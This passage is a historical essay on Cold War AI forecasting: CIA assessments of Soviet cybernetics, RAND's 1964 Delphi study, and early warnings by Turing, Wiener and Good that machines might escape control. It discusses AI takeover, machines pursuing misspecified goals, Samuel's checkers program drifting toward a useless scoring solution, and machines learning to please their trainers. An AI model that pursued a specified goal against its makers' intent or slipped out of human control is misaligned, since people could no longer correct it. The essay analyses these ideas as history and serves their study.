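The warnings continued despite the panel. In February 1964 the CIA sent a secret report on Soviet cybernetics to about a hundred people across the government. That July the CIA (1964) produced a narrower, more careful report, *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, based chiefly on openly published Soviet literature available by May 1, 1964.

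They called AI a "far out" field that scientists had barely begun to explore and whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. They wrote that if AI did improve decisions about the economy or national strategy, it would "make a strong contribution to a relatively monolithic system, such as the Soviet one." A machine that made good decisions would most benefit a government that already made its decisions centrally.

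The analysts concluded that Soviet work was about as advanced as American work and would probably progress as fast or faster. They expected significant theoretical results within five years, and thought Soviet engineers would probably be able to build the equipment. They based their forecast of its pace largely on official support. Soviet scientists could also debate the nature of mind with unusual freedom, which the analysts took as a sign of how much the regime valued the research.

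Elsewhere the analysts qualified this conclusion, acknowledging that the field had no standard criteria. An American who favored one approach and found nothing like it in the Soviet Union would judge the Soviets to be behind, while opponents of that approach would say the Soviets had sensibly abandoned it. In several cases only the titles of Soviet papers had reached the West. To assess self-organizing systems, which change their own structure as they learn, the CIA compared papers from a 1961 symposium in Kiev with those from a 1959 American conference. The topics and level were similar, so the analysts put the Soviets two to three years behind as of 1961. On planning and induction, they found both countries at an early stage.

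The analysts had results to examine in pattern recognition, where computers learn to sort images. M. A. Ayzerman of the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow taught a computer to read handwritten digits. He represented each image as a point in a many-dimensional space, and each training example raised a kind of hill around its point, highest in the middle and falling with distance. The computer assigned a new image to the digit whose hills were highest at that image's point. With ten training examples of each of five digits, it read every test image correctly. With all ten digits, it got 85 percent right. The analysts pointed out that the method closely resembled an American device about to enter service for identifying sonar contacts.

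### What the Soviet program achieved

The CIA's analysts were right about the theory. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik built on the hill method in work that led to support vector machines, which became one of the most widely used techniques in machine learning. Vapnik had spent much of his career at Ayzerman's institute.

The analysts were wrong about the equipment. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute, which the government founded in Moscow in 1963 to design a computerized system for running the economy, had a few crowded rooms and no computer. According to Gerovitch, it got a slow, unreliable machine in 1967 and put it in a local high school. Its first "network" linked two computers. All of Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Yet the CIA had reported that architects were drawing up plans for the system's Moscow center on a site already chosen. The agency's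 *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) counted 350 computer centers that might become nodes in a national network.

Bureaucrats did more than engineers to defeat the plan. Computers that managed the economy would have taken power from the ministries that already managed it, so officials delayed the reform with reviews and reorganizations until it stopped. The institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defense, which was building its own network, to let civilians share it. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for, and that if it cooperated with the economists, neither would get any. Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation* that Soviet scientists and officials kept proposing national networks until 1989, and none succeeded. Ministries bought computers for their own use, and Kurek reports that by 1985 economic agencies were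 producing 800 billion documents a year.

Hardware remained a weakness. Holland (1974) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review* that when the Soviet bloc unveiled a new joint line of computers in May 1973, after repeated delays, very little of the equipment on display was in operation. Soviet AI research continued. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* traces the Academy of Sciences' program through the 1970s and 1980s and places it within a wider movement to make Soviet government more rational.

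Schlesinger's date of 1970 therefore passed without self-teaching computers running Soviet industry. This did little to weaken the race argument, which Feigenbaum himself made about Japan in the 1980s. Supporters of such an argument only have to show that a rival might succeed, and they can always say later that the danger was real when they described it.

### Smarter than one man, but not than society

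The race argument was about who would have decision-making machines first. Soviet scientists were also debating what such machines might become, and Americans knew it. Wiener lectured to an audience of 500 to 700 in Moscow in June 1960, while Feigenbaum was there. Most of the questions were about how brains compare with machines. The loudest applause came when Wiener said he believed that human creativity would always find a higher level than a machine's.

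The CIA described a larger debate at a June 1962 meeting in Moscow, where about a thousand specialists discussed the philosophical problems of cybernetics. They argued over whether a machine could surpass people, particularly in creative work such as posing new problems. The neurophysiologist P. K. Anokhin thought it could not, because a machine can only solve problems that people assign, using methods that people give it. Glushkov and the engineer A. A. Feldbaum answered that existing machines could already set themselves a series of smaller problems, and solve them, in the course of solving a complicated one. Glushkov believed that an artificial system could reproduce any form of human thought. He said a machine could be smarter than one person or even a group, but not smarter than human society as a whole, because people had made machines for their own use.

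Anokhin and Glushkov argued about something close to the subgoals of the General Problem Solver, and about whether a machine's aims remain those of its makers. Glushkov's reassurance that people build machines for their own use is weak. It explains why they build a machine, but it does not guarantee what the machine will do once it sets its own intermediate problems.

The CIA's analysts reported all this accurately, under the heading of philosophy, as evidence that Soviet scientists enjoyed rare intellectual freedom. They also reported the official view, set out in the party journal *Kommunist*, that production was becoming too fast and complex for people to control, and that automatic control machines must replace them in such cases. M. V. Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, wanted engineers to copy nature "creatively rather than literally" and so improve on it. The analysts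 took this to mean building machine brains that surpassed human ones.

They judged the threat such a program posed to the United States by comparing the two countries' progress. They did not discuss whether Soviet officials could correct a planning machine that outperformed them, or how the officials would set its goals. Soviet planners already faced the second problem. Factories with targets set by weight made needlessly heavy goods, and a self-teaching computer given the same targets might have learned to do so more efficiently.

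## 1963 to 1973: what RAND's experts were asked about automation

In June 1963, while President Kennedy's panel was looking into the supposed cybernetics gap, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer mailed the first questionnaires of a study that covered the next fifty years. Gordon was an aerospace engineer who consulted for RAND, and Helmer was a mathematician on its staff. They finished polling in January 1964 and published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that September. The report reprints the questionnaires in an appendix, so readers can check what Gordon and Helmer asked and left out.

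### How a Delphi study works

RAND devised the Delphi method in the late 1940s. In an early military experiment, which Norman Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts imagined themselves as Soviet planners choosing targets in American industry. They estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. The 1964 study applied the method to a much wider range of subjects.

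Helmer distrusted committees because he thought experts who meet face to face give way to a good talker or to the majority, and cling to opinions they have already voiced in public. He hoped anonymous questionnaires sent by mail would avoid both problems.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of these respondents were from RAND, and the 82 included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, and one military officer. The outsiders included the philosopher Carl Hempel, the physicist Dennis Gabor, and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and typically about fifteen people answered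 each one.

The first questionnaire asked the automation panel to name likely developments and suggested fields such as medicine, communication and education. Gordon and Helmer combined the replies into a list of nearly forty items. In the second round, respondents spread 100 points of probability for each item over periods running from the next few years to after 2013. From these points the organizers worked out the year by which each person gave the item an even chance of happening. For automatic decision making in industrial and national planning, the median of these years was 1979 and the quartiles were 1977 and 1997, so a quarter of the panel expected it before 1977 and a quarter after 1997.

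In the third round the organizers announced which items the panel mostly agreed on and asked about some of the others again, rewording a few. They asked panelists whose predicted year fell outside the middle range to explain why. In the fourth questionnaire they shared the dissenters' reasons with the whole panel. Some dissenters, for example, doubted that computers would soon interpret medical symptoms, because bacteria and viruses adapt and doctors would have to keep revising the rules of diagnosis.

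Opinions converged when the organizers repeated a question, and the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to about five eighths of its original size. The automation panel converged least, with its gap shrinking to 73 percent. Turnover makes these figures hard to interpret, because only 15 percent of the automation panel answered all four rounds and 42 percent answered just one. A median could move because people had changed their minds or because different people were answering.

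Respondents also disagreed more about events they expected further in the future. If the median date was x years away, the quartiles fell on average at about two thirds of x and five thirds of x. For an event with a median date of 2000, thirty-six years ahead, the quartiles would typically be 1988 and 2024. Respondents gave the year by which they felt 90 percent sure the event would have happened, which was about 1.8 times as far off as the even-chance year.

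### The machine with an IQ above 150

One item on the automation panel's second questionnaire asked when computing machines would become the "most significant intelligence on earth." The panel disagreed widely, and the upper quartile was "never." The science panel had received almost the same item, but its members agreed early that this would not happen for decades, if ever, and the organizers stopped asking them about it.

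Gordon and Helmer rewrote the item for the automation panel. In the third questionnaire, they asked when a machine would be able to comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was now 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. The word "comprehend" still caused trouble, so in the last questionnaire they explained that it meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

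Gordon and Helmer presented this as an example of better wording improving agreement, and by their own measure it did. The quartiles of an item with a median of 1990 would on average have been 26 years apart, and this item's were 16 years apart. But the two wordings describe different things. A machine could score above 150 in a laboratory without affecting anyone outside it. Anyone asked to imagine machines in place of people as the most significant intelligence on earth might soon wonder who would be in charge. The new wording made the item easier to date by removing the part that raised the question of control.

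The method encouraged this change. Organizers who want experts to agree on a year will prefer an event that everyone would recognize when it happened, and people agree more easily on a test score than on who is in charge. Nothing in the study suggests that a sponsor wanted the change.

### Twenty-five dates

The final list for automation had 25 items, each with a median date and quartiles. They can be sorted by what they ask.

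| What the item asks | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| When machines will do a task, or how widely people will use them | 20 | Language translation with correct grammar; robots that collect refuse; automated highways; the IQ test |
| How automation will change work or society | 4 | Displacement of 25 percent of the work force in offices and services; a guaranteed economic minimum for the world's population |
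| How people might misuse machines | 1 | Centralized, possibly random, wiretapping |
| Whether a rival will have the machines first | 0 | |
| Whether machines will do what their makers intended, and whether people can correct them | 0 | |

A few items could go in more than one row, but moving them would not fill the empty rows, and neither does the appendix. The four automation questionnaires contained no questions about how anyone would notice that an automatic planner was pursuing the wrong thing, or who could overrule it. They also contained none about Soviet automation, although Armer had been warning of a race since 1960 and RAND was translating Soviet papers on computing in the same years. The automation study therefore supports the claim that defense-funded forecasts put capabilities first, but not that they put adversaries first.

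The experts share responsibility for the omissions. They had supplied the items in the first round, and the second questionnaire left blank lines for additions. They volunteered wiretapping and the rise of machine intelligence, so they were willing to name unpleasant possibilities. The appendix lists Isaac Asimov as a respondent, without giving his panel. He had been writing stories since the 1940s about robots that obey their built-in rules and still cause trouble.

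Two items came close to the missing subject. For one, the panel estimated when factories would build computers "with motivation by education," and the median answer was between 1979 and 1990. A computer that is taught its motives might learn some that its teachers did not intend, but the organizers asked the panel only when such computers would exist. The other item, computer systems that would make most legal decisions, was on an earlier list. The organizers dropped it before the final round and kept only a machine that looks up legal information.

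### Unemployment and its ten remedies

The organizers did ask the automation panel directly about one danger. In the second questionnaire, they noted that some industries had raised productivity while cutting jobs. They then asked whether the drive toward automation was likely to cause revolutionary social upheavals, and how the country could benefit from automation while limiting unemployment. Almost everyone considered the problem very serious, and a third of the panel expected social upheavals. The majority thought suitable measures, taken in advance or afterward, would prevent severe disruption.

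Panel members proposed ten measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and probability. They put creating new types of employment first, followed by retraining, a large vocational training program and education for the enjoyment of leisure. Aid to poor regions and two years of compulsory schooling after high school came in the middle. They rated a work week 20 percent shorter, public works on the scale of the 1930s and retirement five years earlier lower. Laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last, and the panel considered them nearly useless and undesirable. One respondent rejected the premise, writing that technological change was no faster than it had been for a century and had no relation to the level of employment.

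All ten measures address the effects of machines that work well. They retrain workers, support them or keep them busy, and leave the machines unchanged. A panel worried about machines that worked badly might have proposed inspections, trial periods or a rule that someone must be able to reverse an automatic decision.

Military money is a poor explanation for this focus on job losses, because civilians were worried about them too. In August 1964 Congress created a national commission on technology, automation and economic progress. *On the explosion of automation* (1964), another RAND paper, predicted that automation would eliminate many industrial jobs and called for training the people who lost them.

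### War by accident, and new uses for civilian machines

RAND's concern with war showed more clearly in the other panels. In January 1964 the median member of the war panel put the chance of another major war at 10 percent within ten years and 20 percent within twenty-five. Gordon and Helmer also asked how such a war would start, and on average the panel assigned 45 percent of the chance to the escalation of a political crisis, 37 percent to the escalation of a minor war, 11 percent to inadvertence and 7 percent to a surprise attack out of the blue, which SAGE's radars existed to detect.

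The war-prevention panel considered 42 ways to make war less likely. It gave a high rating to having both sides develop protected weapons that respond only after a delay and so cannot launch a surprise attack. The delay gives leaders time to correct a mistake. The automation panel could have applied the same idea to automatic planning, but nobody asked it about mistakes.

The weapons panel instead rated each proposed system from 0 to 10 for effectiveness and for feasibility, and estimated when it would be available at the present pace of work and under a crash program. For more than half the systems, the panel thought a crash program would cut the wait at least in half. The panel's list included battlefield computers, robot sentries and the use of computers to piece together intelligence reports. A forecast in this form is nearly an argument for a bigger budget, because it shows how many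 years the money would save.

Gordon and Helmer then went through the other panels' forecasts and added their own suggestions for military uses. They warned that these were extrapolations and not predictions.

| Civilian forecast | Median date | Military use the authors suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of all aircraft by air traffic control | 1974 | Complete tracking for the Air Defense Command |
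| Automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Better procurement planning and help in directing combat |
| Direct connection between a brain and a computer | 2010 or 2020, depending on the panel | Faster tactical decisions and space combat |
| Cheap, simple birth control | 1970 | Secretly putting contraceptives in an enemy's water supply |
| A guaranteed economic minimum for the world | 2024 | Removing a cause of war, and so the need for weapons |

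The table shows RAND's main business, defense, more clearly than any other part of the study. The study took a machine that a civilian panel had imagined choosing industrial investments and moved it to a battlefield, without stating what else would have to be true before anyone could trust it there. It treated almost any forecast this way, as the birth control entry shows, so machines got no special attention.

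### What the authors feared, and what surprised them

Gordon and Helmer closed with four warnings. They called even a 20 percent chance of major war within a generation intolerable. They doubted that the world would share its growing supplies of food and energy fairly in time to keep up with population. They warned that automation might leave only "the very ablest people" with work, so that earning a living would become a privilege and most of the population would be "economically useless." They also warned that biologists might soon be able to extend the lives of chosen people and control heredity, and they thought the dangers too obvious to spell out.

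The organizers of the Delphi study wrote its conclusions as well as summarizing the experts' answers, and on automation they went further than the experts had. The panel had put protecting service jobs at the bottom of its list, but the organizers wrote that services might have to be protected from automation and given social status.

They also listed the ideas that had surprised them, including the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves. The phrase came from the science panel's last questionnaire, which included it among eight possible changes in the way scientists work. The panel agreed that four of the eight were both desirable and likely, but computers as colleagues was not one of them. A colleague can disagree with you and be right, and can also have aims of his own, but the report moves to the next item without discussing either possibility.

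### Scenarios and *The Year 2000*

A Delphi panel estimates when individual events will happen, but Herman Kahn preferred to connect events. At RAND in the 1950s he began writing scenarios, made-up sequences of events that help people think through decisions. By the usual account he took the word from the writer Leo Rosten, who knew it from Hollywood. Kahn wanted to know how a crisis might turn into a nuclear war step by step, and what each government could do at each step to stop it. A scenario writer has to say who acts, what they know and what they could do instead, so scenarios suit questions about control better than requests for dates do. Kahn had already imagined a Doomsday Machine to make people think about weapons that nobody could call off.

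Kahn took the method with him to the Hudson Institute. He and his colleague Anthony Wiener contributed to the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up under the sociologist Daniel Bell. In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the academy's journal, the commission said it wanted to suggest "alternative futures" for people to choose from, more than to make predictions. Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* came out the same year.

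Kahn and Wiener roughly measured a computer's power by dividing the size of its memory by the time it needed for one addition. That figure had been growing tenfold every two or three years, and at the same pace it would grow by a factor of between 10^11 and 10^16 over the next 33 years. The extrapolation held up well, since the largest computers of 2000 had millions of times the memory of the largest in 1967 and ran more than a million times as fast. Kahn and Wiener expected computers to match or surpass some of people's most human-like intellectual abilities by 2000, perhaps including creative ones. They thought that finding an ability permanently beyond computers would be among the century's most important discoveries.

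Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred likely innovations included household computers, computers as assistants to professionals, the centralization of personal and business records, and new techniques for the surveillance and control of individuals. The last two are forecasts of misuse, and a clearer warning than the single wiretapping item of 1964. Kahn and Wiener also described a "standard world" and several alternatives in which nations cooperated more closely, turned inward, or fell into disorder. These alternatives varied the relations between countries, not the behavior of machines. Kahn could have used his method to trace how people lose control of a computer, but he applied it mainly to governments.

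### When somebody asked about a takeover

In 1966 Marvin Minsky, whose AI group at MIT was funded by ARPA, wrote that it was unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people "could retain some sort of control of the machines," assuming they would want to. Arthur C. Clarke, who had answered RAND's questionnaires, quoted the passage in his essay *The Mind of the Machine* and complained that very few, if any, studies of the social impact of computers had yet faced the problem. Minsky's remark is evidence that a researcher with defense funding could raise the subject in public.

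Surveys in the early 1970s went to people who built such machines. For *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler and colleagues asked AI specialists to estimate when a list of possible products would arrive. Firschein and Fischler worked at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto. Their coauthors Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where ARPA had paid for a well-known robot project. The conference record lists their employers but no sponsor, and their closeness to defense money does not show that it paid for the survey.

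The other survey asked when machines would match human intelligence. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports this poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who led research in that field at the University of Edinburgh, published the paper in *Nature* in February 1973, based on lectures he gave in London the previous November. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, about a third of those polled expected machines to match human intelligence within 20 years, about a third expected it to take 50 years, and the rest expected it to take longer.

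The poll also asked respondents to rate the risk of a "takeover" by AI as negligible, substantial or overwhelming. About half chose negligible, and most of the rest chose substantial rather than overwhelming. The poll asked about both timing and risk, as surveys of AI researchers do now. Firschein and Coles also printed its results, so American forecasters with defense connections knew about them.

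The poll has weaknesses. Michie said little about how the 67 were chosen, and AI Impacts could not tell whether he had run the poll himself. "Takeover" might mean machines that seize power or people who gradually hand it to them. Opinion could also have changed in the eight years since RAND's study, and in 1968 *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Clarke co-wrote, had shown millions of people a computer that kills its crew. The answers don't establish what the 1964 panel would have said, but they show that experts of the period had opinions about losing control of machines and would give them if a questionnaire let them.

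Michie already took the subject seriously. In June 1972 he and nine others from AI research and related industries met at the Villa Serbelloni, the Rockefeller Foundation's conference center on Lake Como, to discuss the threats machine intelligence might pose to humanity. The foundation had also funded the 1956 Dartmouth meeting.

### RAND turns on its own method

By then Delphi had spread far beyond the Air Force. Helmer and Gordon helped found the Institute for the Future in 1968. Early reports in its archive include a Delphi study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont and a set of forecasting methods for the state of Connecticut. The method moved easily to new clients, and the questions changed with the client.

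Harold Sackman of RAND thought the Delphi method unsound. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the standards that the American Psychological Association and other bodies set for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman found that organizers seldom defined who counted as an expert, and that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. He also found that vague questions produced ambiguous results, that respondents gave snap judgments on complex issues, and that the feedback between rounds produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus." He recommended that governments, companies and other institutions drop conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it.

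The 1964 study supports several of these complaints. It acknowledges that perhaps a majority of its questions were ambiguous, and the median for the IQ machine moved as the wording changed. Sackman acknowledged that he had not surveyed all the applications, and that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable.

The Air Force paid for this report. A manager at RAND pressed Sackman for more balance, and colleagues attacked his draft in two "adversary" seminars, but he remained free to reach his own conclusions. The Air Force had helped to create the method he criticized, so its funding of the report suggests that it did not want only welcome answers. Sackman was mainly concerned with whether the answers could be trusted. Even a panel that met all his standards would have estimated dates only for the items on its questionnaire.

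Joseph Coates, a specialist in assessing new technology, replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point. Coates saw Delphi as a way to gather considered judgment on problems too complex for any adequate model, and he thought it should not be judged like a laboratory experiment. Gordon and Helmer had already made a similar case. They argued that governments plan decades ahead whether or not anyone can predict that far, so the alternative to a careful poll is a casual guess. Vague wording and doubtful expertise harm a committee's advice at least as much as a Delphi poll's.

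They also answered the objection that a published forecast can make itself true or false. In their example, an announcement that the United States was about to lose the race to the Moon might lead Americans to redouble their efforts and win. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once people have heard the forecast x. A forecast x₀ is still right after publication if f(x₀) = x₀, and such a forecast exists as long as people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

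As an invented example, suppose the chance of losing is 80 percent if nobody makes a forecast, and announcing a probability x lowers it to f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. A forecaster who announces 80 percent will be wrong, because the chance drops to 40 percent, while one who announces about 53 percent will be right. The argument shows that an honest forecast is possible, but not that anyone can work out f, and the authors conceded that respondents might shade their answers to influence events. This matters for any argument about a race, because people who announce that a rival is ahead usually hope to make it untrue.

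### How the dates turned out

In a short article for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counted many successes, including artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translators. She also noted some clear failures, such as the population panel's forecast of about 8 billion people by 2100, when the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. Bauman mostly checked whether each predicted development had happened. The predicted dates are a harder test. The space panel, for example, expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and a landing on Mars by 2000.

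The automation dates held up best where the task needed equipment and investment. The panel expected automated rapid transit in the second half of the 1970s, and San Francisco's BART opened with automatically controlled trains in 1972. The panel's dates were far too early for anything that needed an understanding of language. It expected grammatically correct translation by 1979, but this became reliable only in the 2010s. Computers began to answer IQ questions in ordinary English, with diagrams, in the 2020s, some thirty years after the panel's median date for a score above 150.

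The panel expected centralized wiretapping last of the 25 items, no earlier than 2024. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency was already collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans and tapping the cables that carry the world's internet traffic.

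## 1947 to 1970: warnings that machines might pursue the wrong goal

The experts on RAND's automation panel could have read stories about machines that cause harm by following their instructions. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots must serve people and guard them from harm. They do this by interfering with everything people do and lobotomizing anyone who resists. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the story in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, which begins with Samuel Butler's 1863 proposal that people destroy every machine before machines came to dominate them.

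Between 1951 and 1970 the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good argued seriously that machines might escape human control. All three had done war work for their governments, Turing and Good as codebreakers and Wiener on antiaircraft guns. Good was still working for a defense institute when he wrote his best-known warning.

### Turing on machines that take control

In 1951 Turing gave a talk in Manchester called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory." He thought that if engineers could build machines that learn from experience, it would "not take long" for the machines to "outstrip our feeble powers." They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

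He raised the subject again that May in a BBC radio talk. He thought people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments. He called the danger remote, but expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

Turing argued in Manchester that machines more intelligent than people should be expected to take control, but he did not discuss what goals the machines would have. A machine that outthinks people might still serve them, so his conclusion needs another premise about goals. Few people could have known of the argument, because it stayed unpublished for decades after his death in 1954.

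In December 1949, John von Neumann, who advised the armed forces and RAND, told an audience at the University of Illinois that machines above a certain complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could "become explosive." He was describing a mathematical property of automata, and in the passages Muehlhauser quotes he did not discuss who would control them.

### Wiener's change of mind

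Bynum recounts in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener's wartime work on antiaircraft guns led him to study feedback systems. After the war, a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a report he had written for the military. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels." He expected the report to help people build guided missiles. He thought the makers of the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they trusted least, and he did not intend to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. He also withdrew from a Navy-sponsored computing conference at Harvard.

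In 1947 Wiener feared misuse, since he assumed the missiles would work as their owners intended. Five years later, in an article on the automatic factory, he again saw the danger in people, writing that the dangers of machines were "not those of an independent will" but came from human stupidity and shortcomings (quoted in Samuel, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, 1981). The simplicity of machines compared with the human body and brain reassured him.

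By the end of the 1950s some machines could learn. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that played checkers. It scored each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces, and adjusted the weights as it played. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this a program could beat the person who had written it. He lectured on learning machines in Chicago on December 27, 1959, and published the lecture in *Science* the following May.

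Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people concluded from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but the machine could finish its task long before they did. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. In 1945, von Kármán had concluded from the same slowness of human reactions that engineers should make military equipment more automatic.

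Learning made the problem worse. A designer who lets a machine set its own weights no longer knows how it reaches its conclusions or the purpose of a particular move. Wiener compared the designer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls because he cannot sense his body's position. People may likewise be able to switch a machine off but lack the information to know that they should.

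Wiener wrote that, in the meantime, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw," a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener pointed out that machines, like the magic in such tales, carry out instructions literally.

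His military example was a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its builders would have to use war games, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under the rules while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival.

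Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they truly want and not "a colorful imitation of it." He was describing misalignment, which in his account leads to disaster only when the machine has the wrong purpose and people fail to notice or cannot intervene in time.

Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing. He argued that masters want slaves to be intelligent and subservient, and that nobody can be completely both. But a Greek philosopher enslaved in Rome had his own aims before he had a master, whereas a machine gets its aims from its makers. Wiener's bottle factory is a better example because it causes trouble without any wish to rebel.

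He ended with the pace of science, rejecting as naive the assumption that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. Many advocates of racing the Soviet Union relied on that assumption.

### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* on September 16, 1960. He conceded that machines can outdo their designers and be dangerous, as cars are, but denied that they have originality in Wiener's sense. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he wrote, it puts out nothing that someone has not put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, "as specified in advance," or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic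 or that the human will is an illusion.

Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will, but Wiener's argument does not require one. A factory that makes too many bottles is only following its program. Samuel was also right that everything his program learned followed from its instructions and the games it played, but he could not have predicted the weights it used to beat him.

In his remark about intentions, he seems to have conceded more to Wiener than he noticed. Wiener was concerned that what people specify can differ from what they intend, and a machine that follows the specification can widen that difference with every subsidiary intention it derives.

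Samuel's program had a small version of this problem. It learned by making its score for a position agree with the score it gave the positions it expected a few moves later, and it received no separate reward for winning. A program can satisfy that rule perfectly by giving every position the same score, which is useless for playing checkers. Samuel tried to prevent this by fixing the weight on the number of pieces. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out that this made the useless solution less likely but still possible. They also note that the program sometimes got worse as it played against itself, and that it improved again after Samuel set its largest weight to zero. They suggest it may have got worse because it had drifted toward scores that agreed with each other but had little to do with winning.

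This story also supports Samuel on one point, because he could see that his program was playing badly and change it. Wiener had written that learning machines "most definitely escape" their maker's completely effective control, but the most Samuel could lose to his program was a game of checkers. Wiener had shown how people might lose control of a faster machine doing more important work, and no such machine existed in 1960.

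The exchange had little effect on the forecasters. Armer listed Wiener's article in the bibliography of his paper on intelligent machines that September but did not answer it. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man."

In 1981 Samuel wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be "largely unjustified." Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but hardly anyone had put a learning machine in charge of anything important, so it was too early to tell whether Wiener's fears were justified. In the same comments Samuel criticized Wiener for underestimating computers in 1952, when he thought they would always be severely limited, a belief he had used to reassure his readers.

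### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good was the main statistician in Turing's codebreaking section at Bletchley Park, where the two discussed machine intelligence and automatic chess. In *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled evaluating the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial neural network, for IBM. He said that the Perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, about how brain cells form connections, prompted him to return to the subject and write about intelligent machines.

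Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

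Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine designs a successor 50 percent more capable than itself, the tenth successor is about 58 times as capable as the original. But if each step is harder than the last, so that the gains are 50 percent, then 25, then 12.5 and so on, no successor ever reaches 2.4 times the original's capability. Good's definition allows either outcome. It also compares the machine with one person, although large groups design computers. Glushkov, by contrast, had distinguished between outsmarting a group of people and outsmarting society as a whole.

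B. V. Bowden said on British television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method." Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the cost.

Good concluded that the machine would be the last necessary invention, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." He thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The condition is somewhat circular, because people would depend on the machine's advice about control while still needing to know whether it was docile enough to advise them honestly. Good expected its builders to teach it partly by reward and punishment, as they would a child. In discussing control, he did not consider that a machine taught this way might learn to please its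 teachers without learning what they meant to teach.

Good's first sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He supported this claim only briefly, writing that such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely and might solve problems created by "microbes and men." He did not mention a Soviet machine among these reasons or explain why waiting would be fatal.

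Good cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes." He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. At those figures, the project would break even on average with a one-in-a-billion chance of success.

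Good admitted that the machine's value might be negative, since the human race might become redundant, and this uncertainty undermines his calculation. If a successful machine is as likely to do a megakeynes of harm as a megakeynes of good, its expected value is zero and even a cheap one is not worth building. The decision to build it depends on the odds of keeping it docile, which Good did not estimate.

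He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was much closer on the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network with great skill in language.

### Good at the Institute for Defense Analyses

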